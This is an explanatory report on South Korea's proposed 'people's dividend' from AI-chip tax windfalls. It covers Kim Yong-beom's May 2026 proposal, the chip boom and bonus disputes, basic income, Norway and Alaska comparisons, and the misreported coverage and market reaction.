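# South Korea's AI people's dividend and President Lee Jae Myung's basic-income agenda

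## Who is involved, and what do basic income and excess tax revenue mean?

The people's dividend (*gungmin baedanggeum*) is a proposal to return part of South Korea's tax windfall from the AI chip boom to all its citizens. Kim Yong-beom, then chief policy aide to President Lee Jae Myung, proposed it in May 2026 and provisionally gave it that name. The press also calls it the "national dividend" or "citizen dividend". Lee built his career on basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, but dropped his pledge of a national basic income before he won the presidency in 2025. In December 2026 parliament created a fund for the windfall, while the leader of Lee's Democratic Party was again calling for a payment to citizens.

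### Lee Jae Myung and Kim Yong-beom

Lee grew up poor, the fifth of seven children. According to the Office of the President's biography, he started factory work at 13, passed school equivalency exams through self-study and earned a law degree in 1986. He then practised as a human-rights lawyer and ran anti-corruption civic groups in Seongnam, a city just outside Seoul. He was mayor of Seongnam from 2010 to 2018 and governor of Gyeonggi, the country's most populous province, from 2018 to 2021. In both offices he had a budget to try out payments to residents, beginning with young adults in Seongnam. The biography credits him with "progressive, welfare-oriented policies" as governor but does not use the term "basic income".

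Lee failed to win his party's presidential nomination in 2017. He won it for the 2022 election but narrowly lost to Yoon Suk Yeol of the conservative People Power Party, now the main opposition. He then led the Democratic Party as a member of parliament. Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office. Lee won the early election that followed and became president on 4 June 2025.

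Two days later he appointed Kim as presidential chief of staff for policy, or policy chief. Kim was a career official who had entered public service in 1987 and worked at the finance ministry and the financial regulator (The Korea Times, *Lee appoints veteran economic bureaucrat as presidential policy chief*, 2025). He had also been a senior economist at the World Bank and first vice finance minister (Jang, *Top office appoints national policy director, newly established fiscal policy adviser*, 2025). Nothing in this record suggests that he had campaigned for basic income.

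The policy chief coordinates the ministries on the president's behalf. The Korea Times' *Presidential chief of staff for policy resigns amid criticism on economic policies* (2026) describes Kim as the "control tower" of Lee's economic policy, overseeing economic, industrial and fiscal affairs and playing a leading part in the tariff talks with the United States. He had no power to change a tax or pass a budget, so his proposals were influential but not binding.

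Kim offered his resignation on 31 August 2026 and Lee accepted it the next day. The Korea Times attributes his exit to two other policies. One was the introduction of leveraged funds, each of which magnifies the movements of a single company's share price. Many small investors lost heavily on them. The other was a tax reform that critics thought unfair to people who own one home but live elsewhere. Lee's approval rating had also just fallen below 40 percent for the first time in one regular poll. The presidential office described the change as routine. The newspaper does not name the people's dividend as a cause, so Kim's departure is poor evidence that Lee had rejected the idea. On 1 October, Lee gave the post to Ha Joon-kyung, an economist who had worked in the presidential office since Lee's term began (Yi, 2026, *President appoints economic growth secretary as new policy chief*).

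### The chip boom and the dispute over bonuses

Memory chips hold the data that a computer's processors work on. The South Korean companies Samsung Electronics and SK hynix control about two-thirds of the world market for them, according to ABC News' *Samsung keeps shattering profit records as AI boom lifts chip demand* (2026).

For decades, computer makers treated memory as a cost to keep down. AI has since increased demand for it, as Lee Seung-woo, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, explains in *반도체산업, 위기에서 슈퍼사이클로* (2026), a magazine issue on the chip industry from KDI, a state think tank. A large language model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, have to be stored in memory. Longer conversations and documents need more memory because the system also stores its working state for everything it has read so far. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and often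 in groups, multiply that demand. Memory had averaged 24 percent of the world chip market over fifty years, and Lee Seung-woo expected its share to approach half in 2026.

Samsung Electronics' *2Q 2026 Pre-Earnings Guidance* (2026) put operating profit for the second quarter of 2026 at about 89.4 trillion won. In the third quarter it reached 107.4 trillion won, or roughly $80 billion, nearly nine times the figure a year earlier. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports that the chip business earned 106.5 trillion of that, which leaves less than 1 trillion for everything else Samsung makes. SK hynix earned an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won in the same quarter, 80 percent of its revenue, according to Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). Operating profit excludes interest, tax and items outside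 the main business, so it overstates what a company has left at the end. SK hynix (2026) put its net profit for that quarter at 39.8 trillion won, less than half its operating profit.

How long the chip boom lasts matters for any plan to share its proceeds. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to persist through 2030, and Samsung expects demand to exceed supply in 2027, though both companies have an interest in predicting strong demand. According to ABC News, South Korea's central bank has warned that the economy is becoming too reliant on chips, which could make an AI downturn more damaging. Chips already made up 24.4 percent of the country's exports in 2025.

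The first open dispute over the money was between companies and their unions. Unions at large South Korean firms had been demanding a fixed share of operating profit as a bonus, and Samsung's largest union announced a general strike for 21 May 2026. The two sides signed a deal the night before, after the labour minister stepped in. The union's leader said that five to six months of bargaining were followed by 80 percent approval in the members' vote, according to *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"* (권, 2026), a report on a later parliamentary hearing.

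Samsung kept the ceiling on its ordinary profit bonus but added a special bonus for chip workers, which in practice removed the ceiling for ten years. 류 (2026) explains in *성과급 갈등, 현금 아닌 자사주로 풀어…삼성전자, 대기업 보상체계 새 기준 던지나* that Samsung pays the special bonus entirely in its own shares. The special bonus came to about $400,000 for some employees, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026), and unions in the car and heavy industries made similar demands.

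Workers in Samsung's television, appliance and phone division got about 6 million won each, and many quit the union in protest. Some 35,000 subcontracted workers, who work alongside Samsung's own staff, got none of the bonus. At the hearing that 권 describes, an opposition lawmaker pointed out that the chip division had lost about 15 trillion won in 2023, and argued that the other division's profits had helped to support it. If that is right, more people could claim to have contributed to the windfall than received it.

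SK hynix had already agreed to put 10 percent of its operating profit into a bonus pool. In August 2026 it expected a profit of 250 trillion won for the year. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, calculates that this would produce a pool of 25 trillion won, or roughly 700 million won for each of about 35,000 employees. The dispute there was over the form of payment. Union members rejected a split of 60 percent shares and 40 percent cash, then narrowly accepted an equal split of shares and cash in September (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*).

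Semafor reported Kim's proposal on 12 May, eight days before Samsung settled. Unlike a company paying bonuses out of its own profit, the state can only hand out money it has collected.

### Basic income and partial basic income

A basic income is a regular cash payment from the state to individuals rather than households. Recipients decide what to spend it on. It arrives every month or every year, so a one-off grant does not qualify. It is universal, meaning that everyone in the country or community receives it, including rich people. It is also unconditional, so nobody has to prove a low income, look for work or do anything else in return.

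The definition doesn't specify an amount or a source of funding. The payment could be far too small to live on, and a government could fund it from income tax, a land tax, the returns on a public fund or a share of company profits.

Most real schemes drop at least one feature. A partial basic income keeps most of them but covers only one age group, occupation or area, such as everyone aged 24 or every farmer in a county. Unlike ordinary welfare, it goes to rich and poor alike within that group. South Korean schemes also often pay in local currency instead of cash. Local currency consists of vouchers or card credit that a local government issues, valid only at smaller businesses in its area and usually for a limited time. It is meant to help local shops as well as recipients, but it limits recipients' freedom to save the money or spend it elsewhere.

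### From a company's profit to excess tax revenue

Much of the confusion over the people's dividend comes from mixing up four sums of money. To see how they differ, suppose a chipmaker earns a taxable profit of 20 trillion won in a normal year and 100 trillion won this year. Corporate tax is a flat 25 percent, and the government, which had expected lower profits, budgeted for 15 trillion won in tax from the firm.

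| Term | Calculation | Amount | Whose money it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess profit | 100 − 20 | 80 trillion won | The company's, until taxed |
| Corporate tax | 25% of 100 | 25 trillion won | The state's, under existing law |
| Excess tax revenue | 25 − 15 | 10 trillion won | The state's, above its forecast |
| Windfall tax (here 10% of excess profit) | 10% of 80 | 8 trillion won | The company's, unless parliament passes a new law |

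If the government returned excess tax revenue to citizens, this company would still pay only the 25 trillion won it already owes, while a windfall tax would add 8 trillion won to its bill.

Excess tax revenue is also an odd basis for a payment, because it measures how wrong a forecast was. If the government had foreseen the boom and budgeted for 25 trillion won, the excess would be zero, even though the company would be just as rich and the government would have collected the same amount of tax. If it had budgeted for 30 trillion, there would be a shortfall in a record year.

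Actual tax forecasts miss by a lot. Oh Jong-hyun, who heads tax research at the Korea Institute of Public Finance, reports in the KDI magazine that corporate tax receipts rose from 55.5 trillion won in 2020 to 103.6 trillion in 2022, fell to 62.5 trillion in 2024 and rose again to 84.6 trillion in 2025. For 2026 the government first budgeted 390.2 trillion won from all national taxes. In March it raised the forecast to 415.4 trillion in a supplementary budget, which parliament passes during the year to change the main one. By midsummer analysts expected receipts to exceed the new figure too. Anyone who quotes an amount of excess tax revenue for 2026 therefore has to say which forecast it is measured from, since the two differ by 25.2 trillion won. Not all of the excess comes from chipmakers, because a rising stock market also brings in tax.

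The law also limits how the government can use the money. Under the rules Oh describes, the government can spend excess revenue within the year only through a supplementary budget, which the law allows only on grounds such as war, disaster, recession or mass unemployment. The government must allocate any excess left at the end of the year in a fixed order. Local governments and schools receive their legal share first. At least 30 percent of the rest goes to a fund that repays public bailout money, and at least 30 percent of what then remains goes toward repaying the national debt. The government can then put the balance into a supplementary budget or carry it into the next year. Any other use requires a change in the law, as the Future Response Fund of December 2026 did.

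The term "windfall tax" also has a narrower sense. Jung Heung-jun, a professor of business administration writing in the same magazine, suggests a special tax on excess profit but declines to call it a windfall tax because, he argues, a manufacturer's profit reflects its own effort. He would spend the proceeds within the industry, on research, industrial estates and the welfare of subcontracted workers, with no payout to citizens. In this report, "windfall tax" means any new, additional tax on excess profit, including his.

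### Timeline

- **2016:** Seongnam, with Lee as mayor, begins to pay its youth dividend.
- **July 2018:** Lee becomes governor of Gyeonggi Province.
- **March 2022:** Lee loses the presidential election to Yoon Suk Yeol.
- **June 2025:** Lee becomes president and appoints Kim as policy chief.
- **May 2026:** Kim proposes the people's dividend; Samsung and its unions settle their bonus dispute.
- **September 2026:** Lee accepts Kim's resignation.
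- **November 2026:** The Democratic Party's leader calls for a payment to citizens under the name "K-Bonus".
- **2 December 2026:** Parliament passes the law that creates the Future Response Fund.

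## What did Kim Yong-beom propose in May 2026?

On the night of 11 May 2026 Kim published a long Facebook post, "A Country at a Different Level", on how South Korea should plan for the age of AI. Some reports date it 12 May, when the press picked it up. He proposed the principle that if the AI boom brought in more tax than the government had budgeted for, part of the extra should go back to all citizens under rules the country had settled in advance. He called this the people's dividend, but he set no amount or starting date and drafted no law. The presidential office called the post his personal opinion.

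### The stock market post of 8 May

Three days earlier, Kim had explained on Facebook why he expected so much extra tax. The KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, had just passed 7,500, and he suspected that this looked odd only because people were using outdated measures. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom: "KOSPI 7,500 Can't Be Explained by Old Metrics"* gives the figures he relied on. The economy had grown 1.7 percent in the first quarter, against a central bank forecast of 0.9 percent. Exports in April were 48 percent higher than a year before, and chip exports more than 173 percent higher. The combined operating profit of KOSPI-listed companies had doubled from 122 trillion won in 2023 to 245 trillion in 2025. Kim attributed the rise in share prices to chips and also to changes in company law that strengthened the rights of small shareholders.

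On tax, Kim thought that GDP, the value of everything the country produces, measured this boom poorly. The government's fiscal outlook starts from a forecast of GDP growth, and real GDP leaves out price rises. If a chipmaker sells the same number of identical chips at twice the price, its taxable profit more than doubles while real GDP barely moves. The most advanced memory chips improve in performance as they rise in price, so statisticians struggle to separate the two changes. A forecaster who works from real growth can therefore badly underestimate tax receipts.

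Kim predicted that if the boom lasted through 2027, tax receipts in 2026 and 2027 would reach historic levels. *Kim Yong-beom: Semiconductor Boom Could Bring Record Tax Windfall* (Choi, 2026) reports that he was counting the corporate tax of Samsung and SK hynix, the income tax of highly paid chip workers, and the effects of a larger trade surplus. He also recalled that in the previous cycle, forecasters failed to predict a surplus in 2021 and 2022 and then a shortfall in 2023 and 2024. On 8 May he proposed better forecasting and a more flexible budget. He discussed who should get the money in the second post.

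### The argument for a dividend

Kim's reasoning on 11 May runs in five steps:

1. AI's demand for memory chips is structural, meaning that it will last and keep growing, unlike the demand behind earlier chip booms.
2. South Korea may therefore earn excess profit year after year.
3. The market will direct most of the gains to people who already have access to productive assets.
4. Those gains rest on an industrial base that the whole nation built over half a century.
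5. Part of them should therefore return to all citizens.

He gave the most attention to memory. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom: "We Must Discuss the Principle of a National Dividend"* (2026), the fullest English account of the post, he argued that AI companies first bought memory for the data centres where they train models. Demand had since spread to inference (running finished models for users), AI agents, robotics and "sovereign AI" (systems that a country controls itself). He argued that each new layer needs more memory than the one before and adds to the earlier demand instead of replacing it, and that customers have to keep upgrading.

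On the supply side, Kim pointed to high technical barriers, a very small number of producers and governments' desire for secure supply chains. He saw South Korea as one of the few countries that make memory, batteries, displays, power equipment and factory automation. He thought the United States led in design but had a limited manufacturing base, while China manufactured on a huge scale but other countries did not trust it as a supplier. In his view, South Korea could therefore change from an exporter whose fortunes rise and fall with the world economy into what he called a technology monopoly economy.

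### Is the boom structural?

This is the weakest step, and Kim worded it as a hypothesis. The memory business has a history of unsteady profits. Samsung's chip division, the source of nearly all the company's profit in 2026, lost heavily three years earlier. Park Su-young, a People Power Party lawmaker on parliament's finance committee, raised this objection the day after the post. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom: "Let's distribute AI windfall gains to the public"* (2026) quotes him as saying that chips have cycles and that nobody knows when this one will end.

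Most of Kim's reasons concern demand, and strong demand doesn't guarantee high profit. Memory makers respond to high prices by building factories, which take years to start production. If the new factories produce more than customers then want, prices can collapse even if customers are buying more chips than the year before. Samsung alone planned to spend more than 100 trillion won on facilities in 2026, according to Slow Letter, a daily digest of the Korean press. Memory makers had heavy losses in 2023 even though a handful of them already dominated the market. That weakens the reply Kim would make, that a handful of producers behind high barriers won't flood their own market.

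The available forecasts don't settle the matter either. SK hynix expects the shortage to persist through 2030. The newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as summarised by Slow Letter, urged Samsung to save cash for a "memory winter" in about three years, and some projections have the cycle turning down from 2029. These forecasts differ less than they seem to, since all describe a boom of several years and none describes permanent excess profit. The record profits since May don't prove Kim right, because an ordinary cycle could also produce them at its peak. Lee Sang-hun, an analyst at IM Securities, advises investors to watch how fast profit is growing instead of how large it is, and to treat slowing growth as the warning.

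A regular payment depends heavily on the boom lasting. Corporate tax receipts fell by two-fifths between 2022 and 2024, so a government that had promised a yearly dividend based on 2022 receipts would soon have been borrowing to pay it. Saving the money, which Kim also mentioned, makes sense even if the boom is temporary, and arguably makes more sense in that case. Some critics preferred other uses for a short-lived windfall. Seo Kyung-ho, a columnist at the JoongAng Ilbo newspaper, wanted it to go to structural reform, new sources of growth and debt repayment.

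As Kim stated it, the people's dividend also suits a surprise windfall better than the permanent transformation he was predicting. If the boom is structural, forecasters will learn to expect it, as Kim had just asked them to do, and the excess over their forecasts will shrink towards zero. A lasting dividend would need a different measure, such as tax from chipmakers above its level before the boom.

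### Who gains, and who built the industry?

Kim's claim that the gains are concentrated is easier to accept. He named the shareholders of memory companies, their key engineers and people with assets in greater Seoul as the likely winners. He thought much of the middle class would get only indirect benefits, such as cheaper imports from a stronger won, limited government transfers and modest gains on their assets. Samsung's bonus deal later that month supported his point about the engineers, since it excluded the subcontracted workers who work alongside them.

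Kim wrote about property again in a 20 June post, quoted by Herald Business. He warned that money had repeatedly ended up in real estate and that he could not say with confidence that this time would be different. If he is right, a boom in chip exports can make housing less affordable for people with no connection to the industry.

Others outside Kim's circle also support the claim that the whole nation built the industry. Lee Jin-soon, a professor at Sungkonghoe University whose argument Slow Letter summarises, calls chips a strategic industry that the state nurtured, and wants rules for sharing the excess profit of such industries and recovering public funds. State support continues under a special law that, according to the KDI magazine, covers chip production, research, training and infrastructure, with five-year plans from a committee that the president chairs. In April, Democratic Party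 lawmaker Moon Geum-joo had made a narrower claim that rural communities should get a share of the chip boom because farmers and fishers had borne the cost of the free trade agreements that opened foreign markets to Korean industry.

Opponents objected on the grounds of property rights. In a July column for the Seoul Shinmun, *국민배당금, 시장경제 질서 존중하는 방향에서 접근해야* (2026), Roh Jeong-tae concedes that the gains from the boom do not belong to particular companies alone, but he puts private property, contract and voluntary exchange first. He draws on the philosopher David Hume, for whom justice consists of stable possession, transfer by consent and the keeping of promises. On that view, helping an industry grow does not entitle people to its profit, because they have already received the wages or prices they agreed to.

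Lee Byung-tae, an emeritus professor at the science university KAIST, was harsher. He said the dividend was the product of a feudal view of companies and infringed shareholders' rights, as Newspim's *이병태 "국민배당은 봉건적 기업관 산물* (2026) reports. He is vice-chair of a committee on regulation that answers directly to President Lee, not an opposition politician.

Both objections are stronger against seizing profits than against spending tax that companies already owe. Shareholders have no more claim on the state's corporate tax receipts than other taxpayers do. But Kim's premise, which gives the public some claim on the gains, doesn't establish how large that claim is or why everyone should share in it. Kim appealed to both past contributions and inequality, but neither fully justifies a return to "all citizens". If past contributions count, a farmer who lost income to imports has a better case than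 a city dweller who enjoyed cheaper food. If the concern is inequality, the money should go to people the boom has left out, and none of it to shareholders and engineers.

### The condition, the complaint and the list of uses

Kim made his proposal conditional on excess tax revenue. Without it, he wrote, a people's dividend is a fantasy (also translated as "a hollow idea" and "a pipe dream"). He added that if his analysis was correct, letting the gains drain away without any principle could be more irresponsible.

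Kim complained that during the chip boom of 2021 and 2022 the government had spent its excess revenue without principles set in advance, and he said the new cycle could be far larger. His complaint is only partly fair, because the law already fixes how the government must divide any excess left at the end of a year. But parliament is free to decide how to spend a supplementary budget before then, and a government with unexpected money has a strong incentive to propose one.

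As for the money itself, Kim suggested that the state could reduce the national debt or build up a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. He also listed five possible uses:

- assets to help young people start businesses
- a basic income for farming and fishing communities
- support for artists
- stronger pensions for the elderly
- education accounts, to help people retrain for the AI era.

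He called the choice among them an open question and said that the principle mattered more than any single programme.

Some of these uses come from a broader plan in the same post. Kim thought that policies to preserve routine jobs would achieve little once AI could do the work. He wanted the state to guarantee everyone one chance in a lifetime to start a business, with a safety net for those who fail. He counted support for artists as a way of distributing wealth, and he valued art and culture because he believed relationships, expression and meaning would remain human when machines took over production. He also called for more immigration of AI specialists, chip specialists and care workers, but not as part of the dividend.

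Hardly anything on the list is a dividend in the ordinary sense, and nobody would get a payment simply for being a citizen. Four of the uses cover the young, rural residents, artists or the elderly, and the education accounts would tie the money to training. Only the rural payment is called a basic income, and the government was already running a trial of one. Together, the programmes could reach most people at some stage of their lives, which may be what Kim meant by returning the gains to all citizens. The Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom's "AI National Dividend" the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* similarly reads the post as a call for a new social contract more than for a cash payout. Still, Kim chose a word that makes people think of money in their accounts, and he never ruled out paying them.

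### Norway and Alaska

Kim's model was Norway, which put its oil revenue into a sovereign wealth fund in the 1990s. He said the Norwegians turned a resource boom into a long-term social asset instead of treating it as temporary luck, and that the returns reach society under fixed fiscal principles. AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* describes the fund as created "to redistribute oil revenues to the population", which suggests payments to individuals, but Norway makes no such payments.

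The Norwegian state first collects its petroleum income from taxes on oil companies, direct stakes in oil and gas fields, and dividends on its shares in the oil company Equinor. It then transfers the net income to the fund, which the central bank invests entirely abroad. Finally, parliament withdraws money each year to cover the gap between the state's spending and its non-oil revenue.

A 2001 spending rule limits these withdrawals. Over time, they should not exceed the fund's expected return after inflation, which Norway first put at 4 percent of the fund's value a year and lowered to 3 percent in 2017. The government can withdraw more in a recession and less in a boom. If South Korea saved 100 trillion won and followed the same rule, it could spend about 3 trillion won a year indefinitely, provided its investments earned the expected return. In Norway, the money goes into the general budget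 and helps pay for hospitals, schools and pensions. Citizens benefit from these services and from lower taxes than they would otherwise pay, but they do not receive direct payments from the fund.

Since 1982, the US state of Alaska has paid a yearly dividend, in equal amounts, to almost every resident who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. The money comes from part of the earnings of the Alaska Permanent Fund. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of Alaska's mineral royalties into the fund, and the state cannot spend the principal. The first dividend was $1,000. Recipients can spend the money as they like, so the dividend is close to a basic income, but it is far too small to live on.

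The Alaskan dividend is also easier to cut than it looks, because the state's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the annual payment. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend during a budget crisis in 2016. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that the legislature has to approve the dividend annually like other spending.

Kim took the word "dividend" from Alaska but used Norway as his example. The programmes he listed are closer to Norway's model, in which the public shares in the wealth through what the state provides. Yet he did not adopt the features that make the Norwegian system work. Norway saves all its net petroleum income, whether or not it was forecast, and so avoids the problem with excess tax revenue. Kim treated a fund as one option among several and proposed no limit on withdrawals.

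The source of the money differs too. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Finance Minister promotes Norwegian resource rent taxation in Financial Times* (2025) traces the policy to an early twentieth-century principle that extraordinary profit from natural resources should benefit the entire nation. It links the principle to the American economist Henry George, who argued that some people grow rich merely through privileged access to land or other common resources. Norway applies the principle through special taxes. An oil company pays the ordinary company tax plus a petroleum tax, which together take 78 percent of each additional krone of profit.

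George's argument does not carry over directly to memory chips because, unlike oil under the seabed, companies have to invent them and build factories to make them. Norway's case for sharing the profit rests on common ownership of the oil, while Kim's rests on his claim about the half-century of national effort, which is more disputable. South Korea also takes about 25 percent of a chipmaker's profit, and Kim told a Chosun Ilbo reporter that he had no higher taxes in mind, so a Korean fund on his terms would collect a much smaller share of the profit than Norway's does. Kim acknowledged that his country's situation was different in nature, and said that the two countries shared only the question of how to turn structural excess profit into something lasting for society.

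### What Kim said afterwards

Kim kept writing and speaking about the windfall until he left office. In the post of 20 June, he called the boom historic. Park (2026) reports in *Kim Yong-beom: "South Korea Experiencing 'Historic Boom'"* that he asked for "imagination and execution" in directing corporate profits and the state's fiscal capacity towards vulnerable groups and future industries.

Four days later he spoke at the Kwanhun Club, an association of senior journalists that holds debates with public figures. He described "K-shaped growth", in which the country becomes richer while some of its people are left behind. He said society needed to debate how to use excess tax revenue and to find a balance between investment in future growth, saving for future generations and welfare during the transition to AI. He also asked whether the boom was a simple cycle or the start of a structural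 change, and iNews24's *김용범 "국가 부유해지는데 일부 국민, 성장서 멀어져"* (2026) reports no firm answer. If it was structural, he said, the country's response would have to change. This was more cautious than his post of 11 May, in which he had argued that the change was structural.

Kim was more definite about help for the young, the first item on his May list. He told the club that the government would use the extra revenue to create a "bold" programme for young people in the following year's budget, according to Newspim's *김용범 "초과세수로 담대한 청년 프로그램 만들 것* (2026). He justified it by contrasting record profits with what he called an extreme employment cliff in the AI era. This turned an open question from May into a budget plan and narrowed the recipients from all citizens to young people.

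In July, Kim shifted his emphasis from sharing the proceeds to building infrastructure. He wrote on 5 July that AI was a revolution in production and that the state had to build power grids, industrial sites and supply chains. He still included welfare, but now described it as an investment that turns excess profit into the next generation's capacity to produce (Sung (2026), in *Chief Presidential Secretary for Policy Kim Yong-beom: "AI Is a Production Revolution"*). On 18 July he argued that AI could need an even larger physical base than shipbuilding or steel had, and asked for fiscal support for it (김 (2026), in *김용범 "AI, 거대한 물적기반 요구…국가 과제는 생산능력 관계 조직"*). Grids and data centres would compete with any dividend for the same tax revenue.

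Then, on 21 July, Kim took up the "AI basic society", President Lee's aim of giving everyone access to AI and a share in its gains. According to 뉴스토마토's *김용범 "AI 시대, 국가 역할은 시장 여는 것"* (2026), he described it as putting a fishing rod in everyone's hands. He wanted the state to treat access to AI as a basic right and to guarantee every citizen a minimum of computing power. 전자신문's *[사설] 'AI기본권' 기업주도 생태계가 답이다* (2026), an editorial, welcomed this as "productive welfare", on a different level from cash benefits. Unlike the May list, a right to computing power is universal, but it provides a service rather than money that recipients could spend on rent.

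The next prominent call for a payment came on 30 November, three months after Kim Yong-beom's resignation. Democratic Party leader Kim Min-seok said it was time to consider using excess tax revenue for a people's dividend or a "K-Bonus" when real incomes were falling. The headline of 이데일리's *또 김용범 국민배당금?...김민석 "초과세수로 K-보너스"* (2026) begins, "Kim Yong-beom's people's dividend again?"

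## Was it a tax on AI profits or a payout to citizens?

Kim Yong-beom proposed a principle for using revenue from taxes that South Korea already collects, not a new tax. One possible use was a cash payment to every citizen, which he neither listed nor ruled out. But on 12 May 2026, Bloomberg and the French news agency AFP reported that he wanted to share out or tax the profits of AI companies, and South Korean share prices fell sharply the same day. Bloomberg did not correct its account until about 21 May. By then the opposition was campaigning in the local elections against a supposed plan to hand out company profits.

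### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Any plan to share the proceeds of a boom needs a source of money and a use for it. A government can make companies hand over part of their profits directly, collect a windfall tax, or rely on existing taxes. It can then pay out cash, fund programmes, save the money in a fund, or repay debt.

A tax on AI profits is a way to raise money and a payout to citizens is a way to spend it, so a plan could include either, both or neither. A government could put all the revenue from a windfall tax towards its debt and pay citizens nothing. It could also send everyone a payment funded by ordinary corporate tax, without raising any company's taxes.

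Kim said there could be no dividend without excess tax revenue, which is the best evidence that he meant existing taxes. That condition would have been pointless for a windfall tax, because a new tax raises money whether or not total receipts beat the forecast. A windfall tax also needs a rate and a threshold above which profit counts as excess, and Kim gave neither.

His language was less clear than his condition. He asked how the country could "institutionalize structural excess profits" for society, and he hoped it would be the first to return the excess profits of the AI era to people's lives. AFP quoted him as calling spending "a portion of excess profits" on social stability a kind of "system maintenance cost". On its own, each remark sounds like a plan for the companies' money. Readers had to infer that the state would tax the profits at the usual rate and pay for the dividend out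 of that tax. The Korean terms for excess profit (*chogwa iik*) and excess tax revenue (*chogwa sesu*) are also easy to confuse.

Some Korean reporters also conflated the two. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) first describes the plan as returning part of chipmakers' excess profits to the public, then, in the next sentence, as redistributing excess tax revenue.

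English-language coverage often left out the tax revenue or described it as a new tax. Bloomberg's early report described a dividend "funded by profits" from the AI industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Plunges... Foreign Media Cite Yongbum Kim's AI National Dividend Proposal*. AFP's story, published in The Star as *South Korea floats AI profit social tax as tech giants boom* (2026), opened with a proposal for "a tax on AI profits" and later called it "the tech tax". Semafor's *SK official proposes AI dividend for citizens spooking investors* described citizens sharing in the profits of the chip boom and noted that the heads of several American AI companies had suggested a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies. Foreign journalists who knew that idea may have taken Kim's post for a Korean version of it.

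Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating 'Citizen Dividend' From AI* (2026), an updated version of the Bloomberg story, changed the wording to say Kim proposed a dividend "using taxes on AI profits". This is literally true, since corporate tax is a tax on profits, but it doesn't make clear whether the tax already exists. AFP's wording was wrong, because Kim had not proposed any tax.

Kim clarified his position the same day. The dividend would come from excess tax and did not mean a windfall tax, according to the headline of *South Korean policy chief Kim says AI citizen dividend* from Newsquawk, a news service for traders. The presidential office said in a notice that the post was his personal opinion, unrelated to any internal discussion or review.

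In a post on X on 13 May, President Lee wrote that Kim had talked about distributing the state's excess tax revenue to the public, and that some outlets had edited this into a plan to distribute companies' excess profits (Sung, 2026, *President Lee Calls Reports on Kim Yong-beom's Remarks About Corporate Excess Profits*). He called their reports "malicious fake news" and asked why they continued after Kim had explained himself.

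The opposition's description of the plan differed most from Kim's. Park Su-young, a People Power Party lawmaker, called it a "corporate profit distribution system" that would simply give companies' windfall profits to all citizens.

| Account | Source of the money | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's post, 11 May | Existing taxes, though he also wrote of "excess profits" | Open: programmes, a fund or debt repayment |
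| Bloomberg's early report, 12 May | AI companies' profits | A "dividend" to the public |
| AFP's report, 12 May | A new tax on AI profits | Programmes |
| Kim's clarification, 12 May | Existing taxes, with no windfall tax | A "citizen dividend", undefined |
| Presidential office's notice, 12 May | No position | No position |
| Park Su-young, 12 May | Companies' profits, taken directly | Handouts to all citizens |
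| Lee's post on X, 13 May | Existing taxes | Distribution to the public |

Nearly all the argument in May was about where the money would come from, and Lee described that accurately. He was less faithful to Kim's proposal on how the money would be used. Kim had suggested that the state might repay debt or build up a fund, neither of which would have given people money directly, but Lee wrote only of distributing the revenue to the public. In defending Kim against the charge of taking company profits, Lee made the proposal sound more like a payout than Kim had.

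### The letter to Bloomberg and the correction

On 14 May the presidential office sent Bloomberg a letter expressing "serious concerns". The office said Kim had never advocated redistributing corporate profits, imposing a windfall tax or transferring private earnings to the public. The Asia Business Daily's *Blue House Protests Bloomberg's "Distorted Reporting on AI National Dividend"* reports that the office demanded a correction and an official apology. The office also complained that Bloomberg's articles and editorials had portrayed Kim as late in clarifying his position.

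The office was right about the source of the money. Its complaint about the word "belatedly" is harder to judge. Kim had made the dividend depend on excess tax revenue from the start, so his clarification did not change his position. But he explicitly denied proposing a windfall tax only after share prices had fallen, and he could have avoided much of the trouble by including that denial in his original post.

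The People Power Party attacked the letter on 16 May. In Financial News' *PPP Slams Blue House Over Bloomberg News Complaint* (2026), party leader Jang Dong-hyuk pointed out that Kim used the term "excess profits" several times and presented Norway's fund as a model. Jang concluded that Kim's true intention was clear, despite the office's claim of a misunderstanding. The party's election spokesman, Park Choong-kwon, called the distinction between excess profits and excess tax revenue "a petty word game".

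Jang was right about the words Kim used. His point about Norway also has some merit, since Norway has a special tax on oil companies, but Kim had praised the country's fund without proposing to copy the tax. The distinction matters because only a windfall tax would increase a chipmaker's tax bill.

The opposition saw the government's demands as pressure on the foreign press. Lee Ju-hee, a spokeswoman for the Democratic Party, replied that correcting factual errors was the government's "obvious duty", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Democratic Party: "Correcting Factual Inaccuracies Is the Government's Duty"*. The government could reasonably ask for a correction because the coverage contained a real error, but its demand for an apology and the president's attack on "malicious" reporting made it easier for the opposition to turn an argument about tax into one about press freedom.

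Bloomberg then issued a correction clarifying that Kim had proposed using excess tax revenue generated from AI profits. It included the office's statement that this was his own opinion and not government policy. On 21 May, President Lee praised the correction on X as "dignified and admirable" journalism, contrasting it with some domestic media, which he accused of fabricating stories and refusing to correct them (The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Praises Bloomberg's Correction on 'National Dividend'*). The correction concerned what Kim had proposed, not whether his post had moved the stock market.

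### Did the post move the stock market?

The KOSPI had risen for five trading days in a row before 12 May and was close to 8,000 for the first time. It then swung by almost 580 points in a day.

| 12 May 2026 | KOSPI | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close | 7,822.24 | |
| Open | 7,953.41 | +1.68% |
| Highest level | 7,999.67 | +2.27% |
| Lowest level | 7,421.71 | −5.12% |
| Close | 7,643.15 | −2.29% |

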